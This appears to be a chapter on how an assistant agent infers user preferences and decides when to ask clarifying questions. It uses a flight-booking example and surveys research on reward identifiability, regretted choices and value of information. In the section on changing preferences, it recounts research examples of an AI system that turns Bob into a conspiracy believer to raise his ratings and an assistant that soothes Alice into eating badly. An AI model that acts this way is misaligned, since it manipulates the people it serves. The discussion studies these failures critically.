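Changing the scale of someone's utilities can change what an agent chooses for them, even if their ranking of the options stays the same. The price-driven traveller values the cheap flight at 10 and the direct flight at 6. If the figures were 20 and 12, they would still want the cheap flight, and an agent that knew they were price-driven would still buy it. But the agent in the first section did not know this, so it averaged over both types of traveller. With the doubled figures, the cheap flight has an expected utility of 0.7 × 20 = 14.0 and the direct flight 0.7 × 12 + 0.3 × 10 = 11.4, so the agent switches to the cheap ticket. The agent cannot tell from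 the traveller's choices which figures are right unless it knows β, because doubling the utilities and halving β leaves every probability in the noisily rational formula unchanged.

Rewards can also move from one moment to another without affecting what a person should do. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved this in 1999 for a technique called *reward shaping*. It gives every state a number, called its potential, and changes the reward for each step:

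new reward = old reward + γ × (potential of next state) − (potential of current state)

The discount factor γ (gamma) is how much a reward one step later counts compared with a reward now. Over a whole trip, the potentials cancel out except for the starting point's, which is the same whatever the person does, so the best policy doesn't change.

Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.95, the stopover airport has a potential of −100, and everywhere else has a potential of 0. The new reward function subtracts 95 when the traveller lands at the stopover and adds 100 when they leave, one step later. Discounted by one step, that 100 is worth 95 at landing, so the trip is worth the same as before. An agent therefore cannot tell from the bookings whether the traveller is indifferent to the airport or hates arriving there and loves leaving.

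This does no harm as long as the agent also uses a γ of 0.95. If it used 0.90, the 100 would count as only 90, and the cheap flight would lose 5 points. The price-driven traveller prefers the cheap flight by only 4, so the agent would buy the wrong ticket. Skalse and Abate (2024) give a similar example in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and prove that, with the standard models of choice, an agent has no guarantee of acting well if γ changes at all between learning the preferences and using them.

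They prove the same for changes in how the world works. Suppose a traveller keeps booking a tight connection that they make half the time. They might value making it at 10 and missing it at −2, or the reverse if they enjoy the free hotel. The average is 4 in both cases, so the bookings fit both explanations equally well. If the airline starts holding the second plane for late passengers, a traveller who wants to get home should keep booking the connection, but one who wants the hotel should stop.

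An agent can ignore these ambiguities if the person's choices really are noisily rational and it acts in the same environment it learned from, because every reward function that fits the behaviour then ranks all possible policies in the same order as the true one. This applies to an agent that rebooks the same commuter flight every month, but not to one that uses last year's domestic bookings to plan a trip to Washington. The second agent would do better with bookings from several kinds of trip, since a preference that explains someone's choices on one kind may fail to explain them on another.

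These results concern the worst case, and few people have such a strong preference for leaving airports. An agent can rule out such preferences in advance as implausible, but it then relies on an assumption about people that it did not learn from this traveller's behaviour.

### Preferences and ways of choosing

So far we have assumed that the agent knows how the traveller turns preferences into choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

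Armstrong and Mindermann assume that behaviour comes from a reward function and a way of choosing, which they call a *planner*. The planner includes everything between wanting something and doing it, such as forgetfulness, impatience and mistaken beliefs. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour. They also assume that the observer knows this behaviour perfectly, so watching for longer would not help.

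They then show that any reward function at all could lie behind the behaviour, if the right planner went with it. The proof takes one line: some planner ignores the reward function and always produces the behaviour in question. For a traveller who always flies direct, the possible explanations include these:

| What the traveller wants | How they choose |
|---|---|
| Direct flights | They pick what they want most |
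| Cheap flights with long layovers | They pick what they want least |
| Nothing in particular | They book direct flights regardless |

All three explanations fit every booking the traveller will ever make. Scientists usually prefer the simplest theory that fits the data, so one might hope that the simplest explanation here is also the sensible one.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation of someone's behaviour does not reveal what they want. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Suppose a traveller books direct flights. Once a program describes what the traveller does, it takes very little extra code to add that they would do it whatever they wanted. To turn the sensible explanation into its opposite, in which the traveller hates direct flights and chooses what they hate, a programmer only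 has to reverse the signs of the reward function and the planner. Simplicity therefore gives almost no reason to think that the traveller likes direct flights rather than hates them.

A realistic explanation will probably be longer than the absurd ones, because it has to describe each of the person's biases and how strong it is. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's preferences would have to separate that effect from how much they like chocolate.

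Some steps of this argument are more secure than others. The proof that any reward function can fit the observed behaviour is trivial and hard to dispute. The result about short programs depends on the programming language, although it holds for any language in which operations such as reversing a sign are short. The claim that realistic explanations are longer is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support by pointing out how much people disagree about what is rational. But even if that conjecture is false, simplicity cannot distinguish a preference from its opposite.

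They conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions*, beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. An observer cannot learn these from behaviour alone, however much of it they see.

### What would break the tie

Watching a person in other situations can show what they want, but only with assumptions about how people behave. Armstrong gives an example in a later blog post, *Figuring out what Alice wants*. Alice calls Bob's bet at poker, either because she expects to win his money or because she is in love with him and wants to lose. Her friends could find out which by seeing how she responds to his flirting, or what she does if she glimpses his cards. Armstrong argues that this works only because they already assume a great deal about how people in love behave. A possible being could want Bob and yet act in every situation exactly like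 someone who wanted his money, but people rule this out because it would not be human.

Armstrong is fairly optimistic. He calls the problem "impossible in theory, but doable in practice", because people make similar assumptions about each other. For example, they usually agree on who is angry, and that drink impairs judgement. An AI system could learn these assumptions and apply them to everybody. A commenter objected that the assumptions are just as hard to identify as the preferences, since both underlie behaviour. Armstrong agreed, but did not think that identifying either was impossible. He suggested looking at how people represent a situation in their minds, since minds that work differently can produce the same behaviour. The commenter doubted that neuroscience was close to being able to do this.

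For an agent that books flights, the argument matters more for ordinary explanations of behaviour than for absurd ones. A traveller who always flies direct may do so out of habit, and no general rule about rationality excludes that. The absurd explanations are not a practical worry. The noisily rational formula already excludes a traveller who picks what they want least, and language models have presumably learned many everyday assumptions about people from human writing, though those assumptions will fit unusual people worst.

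Another reply is to build better models of how people choose. Skalse and Abate review several attempts. Owain Evans and colleagues allowed for people who give too much weight to the immediate future. Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn people's biases from data instead of assuming them, but ran into considerable practical difficulties. Lawrence Chan and colleagues confirmed in experiments that a wrong model of choice can cause large errors about preferences, and found that the errors shrink as the model improves.

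### When the model of choice is slightly wrong

A nearly correct model of how a person makes choices does not guarantee that an agent will infer nearly correct preferences. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate prove that if the agent is even slightly wrong about a person's discount factor, or about how that person's actions affect the world, the reward function it infers may be almost unrelated to the true one. Published estimates of how much people discount the future vary widely, so agents are likely to make at least the first mistake.

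They also consider a person whose behaviour differs slightly, for any reason, from what the model predicts. Again there is no guarantee, but this result is less alarming than it sounds because their measure of error ignores how strongly a person cares. Two travellers who very slightly prefer opposite flights count as far apart, although neither would lose much by getting the other's ticket.

An error about β, by contrast, changes the scale of the inferred rewards but not the ranking. This holds under Skalse and Abate's assumption that the agent knows exactly how often the person makes each choice. An agent that has seen only one booking does not know this, so β still matters a great deal. In the earlier flight example, one booking raised the probability that the traveller was time-driven to 0.44 or to more than 0.999, depending on β.

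These are all worst-case results, and a single contrived reward function is enough to rule out a guarantee. Skalse and Abate suggest that an agent might avoid the problem by considering only a limited set of reward functions, as long as the set includes the true one. Their results show that an agent cannot assume its model of how people choose is close enough without checking it. They do not show that inference usually fails, and Chan and colleagues' experiments suggest that better models do help.

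### The employer's ticket

Agents are more likely to go wrong by misunderstanding the circumstances of a choice. In the previous section, one direct booking raised the probability that the traveller was time-driven from 0.30 to 0.78, on the assumption that the traveller had paid for the ticket. If their employer had paid, a price-driven traveller would have lost nothing by flying direct, so both types would have chosen the direct flight and the probability would have stayed at 0.30.

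At 0.30 the agent would still narrowly favour the direct flight, so the mistake might go unnoticed. But suppose it also finds the booking with the nine-hour stopover. The traveller did pay for that one, and a price-driven traveller is four times as likely to choose it. If the agent knows who paid for each ticket, it puts the probability that the traveller is price-driven at 0.90 and buys the cheap flight, but if it thinks the traveller paid for both, it puts the probability at only 0.53 and buys the direct one.

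More data of the same kind makes this worse. After three direct flights on the employer's account, the mistaken agent is more than 99 per cent sure that the traveller is time-driven. An agent that knew who had paid would still put the probability at 0.30 after a hundred such flights. It would need a different kind of booking, such as one for a holiday, to learn more.

Often the agent won't know who paid. It can then average over the possible circumstances, where c stands for a circumstance that is equally common among both types:

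P(e | θ) = sum over c of P(c) × P(e | θ, c)

If there is an even chance that the employer paid, a time-driven traveller would have booked the direct flight with probability 0.997 and a price-driven one with probability 0.56. The booking then raises the probability that the traveller is time-driven from 0.30 to 0.43, much less than 0.78.

Employers are only one source of confusion. The table gives some others.

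| What the agent finds | What may explain it | What would help to tell |
|---|---|---|
| A direct flight bought for full fare | It was a gift for an elderly parent | The passenger's name |
| An hour spent reading about first-class suites | Passing curiosity | Whether the traveller has ever bought one |
| Ten flights in a row with one airline | Habit | What the traveller did when its fares rose |
| A ticket with a 14-hour layover | Nothing else was available | The other flights on sale that day |

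The gift is good evidence of what the traveller wants for their parent, and the agent should remember it when the parent next needs a flight. It is weak evidence of what the traveller would buy for themselves. People can read about first-class suites without paying for one, so travellers who choose flights by price may read about them as often as anyone else.

Habit is harder to classify. A traveller may book with the same airline because they like it, because they have never looked at another, or because they would rather not spend an evening comparing fares. In the last case, the habit reflects a preference for less effort rather than for the airline. An agent that compares fares for them removes the reason for the habit, so it can reasonably suggest other airlines.

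If only one ticket was on sale, both types of traveller would have bought it, so the agent can't learn from the purchase which type it is dealing with. Skalse and Abate cite work by Rachel Freedman and colleagues showing that a mistake about which options a person had can sometimes be catastrophic for inference. A purchase record usually lists only what the person bought, so an agent learning from it has to find out what else was on offer.

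### Choices people regret

Even an agent that knows the circumstances may misread a choice, because a person may choose something they would rather not have chosen. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives the example of a party guest who finishes a bowl of crisps. The host might conclude that the guest loves them and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping someone will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, the host would probably be right to refill it.

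They model a person using an online platform as two decision-makers. One is impulsive and responds only to the item on the screen. The other looks ahead and has a considered view of how long to stay. After each item, the impulsive side keeps the person there with probability *p*, whether or not the considered side wants to continue. The considered side's interest survives each item with probability *q*. While it lasts, each item is worth *v* on average, and every item costs *W* in time that the person could have spent elsewhere. The expected benefit of a visit is:

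(v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p)

The left-hand part is the benefit while the person is interested. The right-hand part is the cost of the time they spend there afterwards because they can't stop. With v = 2 and W = 1, the model gives these results:

| Content | q | p | Items viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.75 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| More interesting | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| More tempting | 0.75 | 0.50 | 5 | 3 |
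| Much more tempting | 0.75 | 0.80 | 8 | 0 |

A platform that sees visits lengthen from four items to five cannot tell whether its users are better or worse off. If it keeps making the content more tempting, visits lengthen until the user's benefit falls to zero. Beyond that point the user stops visiting altogether, which a platform that took long visits as a sign of happiness could not explain. Kleinberg and colleagues also describe content that becomes more valuable as it becomes more tempting, and in that case some temptation leaves users better off.

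The platform in this model has no profit motive and is designed only to benefit its users, but it fails because it judges their wishes by their behaviour. An agent that works solely for the user could fail in the same way, and Kleinberg and colleagues make this point about a browser plug-in that reorders content on the user's behalf. Suppose a traveller often buys seat upgrades late at night and regrets them in the morning. An agent that learned from the purchases would buy the upgrades sooner and more reliably.

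Kleinberg and colleagues treat the wishes of a person's considered side as what the person really wants. This is one of the normative assumptions Armstrong and Mindermann have in mind, and it is not always right. Someone who books a weekend away on impulse may be very glad they did, and the experiments on constructed preferences showed that people's considered views can also depend on how they are asked.

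### Preferences that change

A person may also still be learning what they like while the agent watches. Abdel Sadek and colleagues showed that the agent can then learn which option the person settles on, but not always how much they prefer it. Once people have settled, they have little reason to try anything else, so their choices stop providing information about the alternatives. If someone's favourite airline drops a route, the agent then has no basis for choosing a replacement.

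The problem is worse when the agent itself changes what the user wants. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for junk food. Later she tells it to forget all that and order her a burger. It is not obvious which request the assistant should follow. If developers had trained the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction, it might have learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than nagging her. Alice would then eat badly and feel content, an outcome that might have horrified her when she made the first request.

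In a second, numerical example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob would now rate being shown them at −100, but once they have turned him into a believer, he would rate it at +100. A system that maximizes the sum of the ratings Bob gives in each round will convert him if it has three or more rounds, because the later ratings outweigh the first.

Relying on Bob's original preferences avoids this, but if Bob already believes the theories when the system learns his preferences, it will keep showing him those theories forever. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which of a person's changing preferences should count. Each either allows influence that the person might not want or makes the system so cautious that it does nothing in many situations.

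They also point out that the numbers may not be enough to determine which influence is acceptable. Bob's numbers could equally describe a person who dreads exercise until they get used to it, and many people would want an assistant to help with that. This is another failure of identifiability, one that even complete knowledge of the person's past, present and future preferences would not resolve.

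A booking agent could influence its user without planning to. If it shows a traveller mostly cheap flights with long layovers, the traveller may get used to them, and each new booking will seem to confirm the agent's estimate of what the traveller wants. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help each other acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count, but friends rarely choose almost everything a person sees, as an agent may.

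### Whether preferences are the right target

Tan Zhi-Xuan, who led the work on CLIPS, and three co-authors raise a more basic objection in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024). They argue that a ranking of outcomes leaves out much about what people value, including why they value it. Some values may not fit on a common scale, so a person may have no fixed rate for trading time with their family for money. A theory about satisfying preferences also leaves open which preferences an AI system ought to satisfy. They propose that AI systems instead follow standards suited to their social role, such as assistant, and that the people affected negotiate those standards.

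On this view, a good travel agent does more than accurately predict what the client will buy. They warn the client about a risky connection, stay within the budget, and don't exploit a weakness for upgrades. This helps in the difficult cases above. A rule against nudging clients towards the preferences that are easiest to satisfy would protect Alice, even if nobody could say which of her preferences was the true one.

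A defender of preferences can reply that the standards for a good travel agent include finding out what the client wants. The agent can't learn from a professional code whether this traveller would accept a 14-hour layover to save $400, so it still has to ask or infer. Somebody also has to write the standards, and strict ones could let an assistant overrule its user for the user's own good. The two approaches are more compatible than the debate suggests. A record of what the user has authorised already limits what the agent may do with its estimate of their preferences, and standards can do the same. The agent still needs that estimate to choose between acceptable flights.

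### The privacy cost of watching

Nearly every remedy for the ambiguities in this section requires more information about the traveller. To recognise the employer's ticket, the agent has to see whose card paid for it. To recognise a gift, it has to know who flew and how they are related to the buyer. To separate habit from preference, it needs years of searches as well as purchases. These details often reveal more about the traveller than the bookings do.

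The agent may also infer things the traveller never chose to share. Repeated flights to a city with a specialist hospital could suggest an illness, and a sudden switch from double rooms to single ones could suggest a separation. Such guesses may be wrong, and the traveller can't correct a guess they don't know about. These guesses also involve other people who never agreed to let the agent learn about them, such as the parent who received the ticket.

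People may also act differently when they know that an agent is learning from everything they do. A traveller may book a sensitive trip on another device, or avoid looking at expensive hotels in case the agent starts suggesting them. The agent then sees a misleading selection of their choices and has no easy way to tell what is missing.

If an agent asks a traveller "Did you pay for this flight yourself?", the traveller can decline to answer, and if they do answer, they reveal one fact and know they have revealed it. When the agent has the booking but not the card records, asking may be more private and more accurate than collecting more data, though it takes the traveller's time.

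## When a question is worth asking

Answering a question takes the traveller's time and attention, so an agent needs a way to tell which questions are worth it. Decision analysts worked one out in the 1960s. The *value of information* is the expected gain in utility from learning an answer before acting, and the agent should ask if this gain exceeds the cost of the question:

value of information = [sum over possible answers of P(answer) × V(after that answer)] − V(now)

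V is the expected utility of the best action, given what the agent believes at that point. The agent calculates the sum before it asks anything. For each possible answer, it updates its probabilities with Bayes' rule and finds what it would then do.

### What an answer is worth

In the flight example, the probability that the traveller is price-driven is 0.7. If the agent has to act at once, it books the direct flight, for an expected utility of 7.2. Suppose it can first ask whether money or time matters more on this trip, and that the answer is always right. It could then buy each type of traveller their favourite ticket, with a utility of 10, so the answer is worth 10 − 7.2 = 2.8.

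People's answers are less reliable than that. If both types of traveller give the right answer 80 per cent of the time, the calculation looks like this:

| Reply | Probability of this reply | Probability of price-driven afterwards | Best ticket | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Money" | 0.62 | 0.90 | Cheap | 9.03 |
| "Time" | 0.38 | 0.37 | Direct | 8.53 |

The average over the two replies is 8.84, so the question is worth 8.84 − 7.2 = 1.64. When one answer in five is wrong, the question loses about 40 per cent of its value.

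The burden of an interruption has to be measured on the same scale as the benefit of asking. If the interruption bothers the traveller as much as losing 0.5 points of utility, asking leaves them 1.14 points better off on average. If they are in a meeting and the interruption is as bad as losing 2 points, the agent should book the direct flight without asking.

A question about a lasting preference can be worth more than this, because the agent can reuse the answer. If the agent expects to book five similar trips, the same answer could be worth up to 8.2, provided the traveller's priorities stay the same. Someone who is short of money this month may answer differently in the spring.

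### Questions that would change nothing

An answer has no value if the agent would do the same thing whatever the reply. The agent that saw the traveller's old direct booking raised the probability that they are time-driven to 0.78. It now expects a utility of about 9.1 from the direct flight, so even a perfectly reliable answer is worth only 0.875. An answer that is right 80 per cent of the time is worth nothing, because the agent would book the direct flight even if the traveller said "money". That reply would raise the probability that they are price-driven from 0.22 to 0.53, and the cheap flight is better only when that probability is above 0.714.

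That reasoning is sound only if the agent has read the old booking correctly. If the traveller's employer paid for the ticket, the probability that the traveller is time-driven should have stayed at 0.30, and the same question is worth 1.64. An agent that misread the booking would skip the question, because the mistake that made it wrong about the traveller also leaves it seeing no reason to check.

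The agent could ask who paid for the old direct flight. If that booking is its only evidence, the answer won't help with the present purchase, because the agent will book the direct flight either way. The question becomes useful if the agent has also found the booking with the nine-hour stopover, because the best choice then depends on who paid for the old direct flight. If, before looking at the bookings, the agent considered the traveller and the employer equally likely to have paid, the answer is worth about 0.44.

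The agent doesn't always gain the most by asking when it is most uncertain. It is most uncertain about the type when the probabilities are 50/50, but a reliable answer is then worth only 2.0, compared with 2.8 at 70/30. At 50/50 the direct flight is a fairly safe choice, while at 70/30 the two tickets are almost equally good, so the agent gains more from knowing which to buy.

Many systems nevertheless decide whether to ask by measuring uncertainty. *Clarify When Necessary* (Zhang and Choi, 2025) estimates how useful a question would be from the entropy of the user's possible intents, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread among them. Zhang and Choi found that this identified the requests that would benefit from clarification better than earlier measures of uncertainty did. Measuring uncertainty is a reasonable shortcut when all mistakes are about equally bad, but it works less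 well when some are much worse than others, as with an agent that both orders lunch and buys non-refundable tickets.

An answer can also matter because it gives permission. Tang and colleagues point out that a question has no information value if the answer would not change the agent's beliefs, its authorisation or the value of its later actions. Suppose the traveller has authorised only the cheapest ticket. After seeing the old direct booking, the agent is fairly sure they would prefer the direct flight but may not buy it. The cheap ticket has an expected utility of 2.2. If the agent asks "May I book the direct flight instead?" and the traveller agrees if and only if they prefer it, the expected utility rises to 10, so the question is worth 7.8. If the agent already had authority to buy either ticket, asking would add at most 0.875.

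### Acting, asking or doing nothing

An agent sometimes has to decide whether to offer help that nobody has asked for. Eric Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, gave a rule for this that designers still use. His example was LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft's Outlook email program. When the user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule something. It had learned to do this from about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to a calendar. It could then prepare an appointment, ask whether the user wanted one, or do nothing.

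Each option has one utility if the user wants the appointment and another if they don't. The figures below are invented and use Horvitz's scale from 0 to 1.

| | User wants an appointment | User does not |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare the appointment | 1.0 | 0 |
| Ask first | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 1.0 |

Let *p* be the probability that the user wants the appointment. Preparing it has an expected utility of *p*, asking has 0.8 + 0.1*p*, and doing nothing has 1 − 0.6*p*. If LookOut could not ask, it should prepare the appointment whenever *p* is above 0.625. If it can ask, it should do nothing when *p* is below 0.29, ask when *p* is between 0.29 and 0.89, and prepare the appointment when *p* is higher.

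The thresholds depend on the situation. Horvitz notes that unwanted help is worse for someone deep in another task, so the system should be surer before it acts. Inaction is worse for someone in a hurry, which lowers the threshold for acting. Unwanted questions are also worse for a busy person. If the utility of an unwanted question falls from the table's 0.8 to 0.6, LookOut should ask only when *p* is between 0.44 and 0.86. Users could set the utilities themselves or set the two thresholds directly.

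LookOut was also designed to ask at a good moment. Horvitz measured how long people read a message before they opened the calendar and found that they spent longer on longer messages, up to a point, so LookOut adjusted its wait to the length of the message. If the user ignored its question, an animated character made an apologetic gesture and disappeared.

A pair of thresholds is easy to program and explain, but it applies only to one kind of action with fixed stakes. Tang and colleagues show that a fixed threshold on the probability that the user needs help is not always optimal, because the best action also depends on how good the proposed help is and how risky it would be. A 90 per cent chance that the user wants something may be high enough to justify adding a calendar entry they can delete, but far too low to justify buying a ticket they can't return.

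Horvitz's rule also takes the utility of asking as given, so someone has to decide that asking a willing user is worth 0.9. Calculating the value of information avoids this by deriving the figure from what the agent would do after each reply.

### Letting a language model estimate the numbers

The flight example has two types of traveller and two tickets. A real request has no such list, and nobody has written down the probabilities. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, have a language model supply them. At each turn, their agent goes through these steps:

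1. The model gives a probability for each thing the user might want.
2. It proposes a few questions with a limited set of answers, such as yes or no.
3. For each question, it predicts how likely each answer is.
4. It adds each imagined answer to the conversation and estimates the probabilities again.
5. The program calculates the value of each question and subtracts its cost.
6. If the best question is still worth more than zero, the agent asks it and starts again. Otherwise it acts.

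They tested this on four tasks. In a guessing game, the agent had to identify one of 100 animals, for a reward of 1. In a medical version, it had to identify one of 15 diseases, for a reward of 10. In the third task, it saw a person's choices from five earlier sets of flights and had to predict which of three new flights they would prefer. In the last, it shopped online for a customer, but the researchers had removed details such as size and colour from the customer's request.

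The main comparison was with a *confidence threshold*, where the agent keeps asking until the model's stated confidence reaches a set level, such as 90 per cent. Other baselines asked a fixed number of questions, asked none, or let the model decide when to ask. On the flight task, GPT-4.1 averaged a reward of 0.36 with Dong and colleagues' method, asking 1.49 questions. With a 90 per cent threshold, it asked 2.82 questions and averaged 0.24. Asking no questions gave 0.17. Asking four every time gave 0.36, so the method's advantage was in reaching the same reward with far fewer questions.

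Dong and colleagues report that their method did at least as well as the best rival in 18 of 20 conditions, which varied the task, the model and the penalty for each question. This is a strong result because they tuned the rivals separately for each condition, while their own method needed no tuning. However, the 18 include some narrow losses counted as ties. For example, with GPT-4.1 and a very small penalty per question, the new method scored 14.14 in the guessing game, while a rival that allowed 20 questions in every game scored 14.40.

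The method also takes the stakes into account, which a confidence threshold cannot do. In one medical example, the model's confidence in irritable bowel syndrome reached 90 per cent after nine questions. With a threshold, the agent would have stopped there with the wrong diagnosis. Because a correct diagnosis was worth so much, it continued to the thirteenth question and changed its answer to constipation. In an animal-guessing example with the same cost per question, the agent stopped after eight questions and correctly guessed alpaca, although its confidence was only 55 per cent. With a threshold, it would have continued to the seventeenth question and given the same answer.

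The averages fit the pattern less neatly than those two examples. In the low-stakes game, at that cost, GPT-4.1 asked more questions with the new method (about 11.5 per animal) than with the 90 per cent threshold (8.5). Gemini 2.5 Flash asked fewer with the new method, as the example would suggest (4.2 instead of 11.3), but it also guessed far fewer animals correctly.

### When the model's probabilities are wrong

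The method clearly lost twice, both times with Gemini 2.5 Flash when the penalty for each question was high. At the highest penalty, it scored −0.96, while an agent that asked nothing scored 0. An agent with correct estimates should never do worse on average than one that asks nothing, because asking nothing is one of its options. The method must therefore have overestimated the value of some of its questions.

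The main weakness of this approach is that it relies on the model's own probabilities, which can be wrong. Dong and colleagues compared how sure the models were with how often they were right, and found a reasonable match for animals but a poorer one for diseases. Such errors can make an agent ask too little. In the flight example, suppose the model puts the probability that the user is price-driven at 0.9 when the evidence supports only 0.7. It would then value the 80 per cent reliable answer at 0.08 instead of 1.64, and buy the cheap ticket without asking.

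A model's stated probability may also differ from the one its decisions reflect. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models for the probability that a patient had a condition, and separately asked them to decide what to do. The decisions helped predict the true diagnosis even after accounting for the stated probabilities, so the models had relevant information that those probabilities left out. The gap was small for the strongest models, which is encouraging for agents that rely on such estimates.

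One precaution is to keep the estimate apart from the decision. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) uses a prompt that contains the evidence but no actions or payoffs, puts it to the model five times, and averages the answers. Researchers can also build tests that do not depend on anyone's estimate. In *From Questions to Decisions* (2026), a solver computes whether each question was worth asking. (A later section covers how well current agents ask.)

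Dong and colleagues' method also simplifies by giving every question the same penalty, although a fifth question probably annoys people more than a first. It also looks only one question ahead, which can lead it to stop too soon. For the agent that puts the probability of time-driven at 0.78, a single answer that is 80 per cent reliable is worth nothing. Two such answers are worth about 0.25 together if their errors are independent, because two replies of "money" would raise the probability of price-driven to 0.82 and change the booking. The agent asks neither question because the method values the first one on its own.

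### When the user can correct the result

Dong and colleagues assume that the conversation ends when the agent acts, but often the user can look at the result and object. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this with a method called REVOIR, which compares what the agent would learn from the user's answer to a question with what it would learn from their reaction to a first attempt.

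Suppose the traveller can cancel a ticket free of charge, always notices a wrong one, and loses 1 point from the trouble of changing it. The agent should then buy the cheap flight first. Price-driven travellers will keep it and time-driven ones will exchange it, so the expected utility is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 9 = 9.7. Asking would give only 9.5, even if the answer were perfectly reliable and getting it took away just 0.5 points. Without free cancellation, the question would have been well worth asking. Free cancellation even changes which ticket the agent should buy, because every traveller now loses the same amount from a wrong ticket, and the best choice is therefore the ticket that the most likely type of traveller wants.

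In tests with simulated users and ambiguous factual questions, REVOIR asked for less clarification overall when users could correct the answers, while the other methods asked for more. In a second set of tasks, an assistant prepared meals for users with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. With examples of other users to learn from, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of the preferences. A model trained specifically to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44 per cent and asked roughly five times as many questions. REVOIR also did about 6 points better than an agent that always asked.

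Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also found that giving ordinary reasoning models more time to think did not make them ask more sensibly. Above a low reasoning setting, GPT-5.4 mini asked for very little clarification and seemed to use the extra effort to write a better answer based on whatever it had assumed. REVOIR looks only one step ahead, and the researchers have not yet tested it with real people, who may miss mistakes that a simulated user would catch.

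### Typical users and unusual ones

An agent that asks only when the average gain exceeds the cost may serve some people badly every time. Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *When to Ask a Question*, study this with a simple model. Each user has a yes-or-no preference about each of *n* features. There are two types of user with opposite tastes, but individuals differ from their type on any given feature with a fixed probability. The system knows how common the types are and how much individuals vary, but it does not know which type it is dealing with. It asks about some of the features and guesses the rest. The user's utility is:

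utility = number of features − number of questions − number of wrong guesses

Suppose a trip has five features, 80 per cent of travellers are of the majority type, and individuals differ from their type on 10 per cent of features. If the system asks no questions, its best guess is the majority's taste on every feature. On average, it gets 0.5 features wrong for a majority traveller and 4.5 wrong for a minority one.

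If the agent asks about one feature, it uses the answer to infer the traveller's type and guesses the other four features to match. The answer points to the right type 90 per cent of the time, and the agent then makes 0.4 wrong guesses on average. When the answer points to the wrong type, the agent makes an average of 3.6 wrong guesses. The overall average is 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 3.6 = 0.72 wrong guesses, so the utility is 5 − 1 − 0.72 = 3.28 for both types.

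| | Majority (80%) | Minority (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No question | 4.5 | 0.5 | 3.7 |
| One question | 3.28 | 3.28 | 3.28 |

In this example, a system that maximises average utility asks nothing. One question would raise utility by 2.78 for each minority traveller and lower it by 1.22 for each majority traveller, but there are four times as many majority travellers. With these values, asking one question raises average utility only when the minority makes up more than about 30.5 per cent of users. Park, Donahue and Raghavan conclude that maximising average utility can systematically under-serve users with unusual tastes.

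The result depends on how bad a question is compared with a wrong guess. The model treats them as equally bad, which seems too harsh for a question answered with a tap on a screen. If a question were less than 0.58 times as bad as a wrong guess, asking one would also be better on average. The result also depends on the model's assumption that all wrong guesses are equally bad. In the flight example, the agent that had to act at once booked the direct flight, which only 30 per cent of travellers preferred, because those travellers had more to lose. Choosing the action that is best on average suits typical users when mistakes harm everyone about equally, but it can suit a minority whose members would suffer much more.

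A designer could also give extra weight to the users who do worst. As that weight increases, the best number of questions in the model rises at first, because the answers help the system recognise unusual users. It eventually falls again, because asking about all five features would prevent wrong guesses but leave every user with a utility of zero.

Real preferences gave a similar result, without the eventual fall. Park, Donahue and Raghavan used 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi and counted each question as 0.3 times as bad as a wrong guess. Four questions were best for the average person. As they gave more weight to inequality, the best number rose to nine and then to all ten. Few people would answer ten questions about sushi. People who know their tastes are unusual could also say so at the start, an easier remedy that the model leaves out. But the traveller who did not think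 to mention layovers would not have known to do this. An agent that remembers answers could also ask a question once and use the answer for many trips, which would help unusual users most.

### When to ask

The value of an answer also depends on when it arrives. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured this using 84 versions of tasks from three benchmarks, covering office work, software repair and the use of online tools. Each version lacked information the agent needed. The agent could not ask for it, but a message from the user supplied it after 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of the steps the task normally took. In other runs, the agent had the full instructions from the start or never received the missing information.

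The table shows the results for online tools, where timing mattered most. A *goal* is what the user wants produced, and an *input* is where to find the data. Success means at least one of three attempts worked.

| When the information arrived | Missing goal | Missing input |
|---|---|---|
| In the original instructions | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| After 10% of the work | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| After 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 |
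| After 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| After 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| After 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 |

A goal supplied after 10 per cent of the work was almost as good as one in the original instructions. By 70 per cent, supplying it no longer helped. These tasks took only 6 to 20 steps, so 10 per cent meant after the first step or two. In one task, the user wanted data in a format suitable for a spreadsheet, and without further guidance the models produced the wrong format. When the correction came halfway through, two of the three models had to throw away three to five steps, and when it came at 90 per cent they had already finished.

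Questions about missing inputs could wait until about halfway through the task, though the gain from asking by then was only three percentage points. An agent that doesn't know which table holds the customer records can often find it by searching, so it loses less by not being told and has a reason not to ask immediately.

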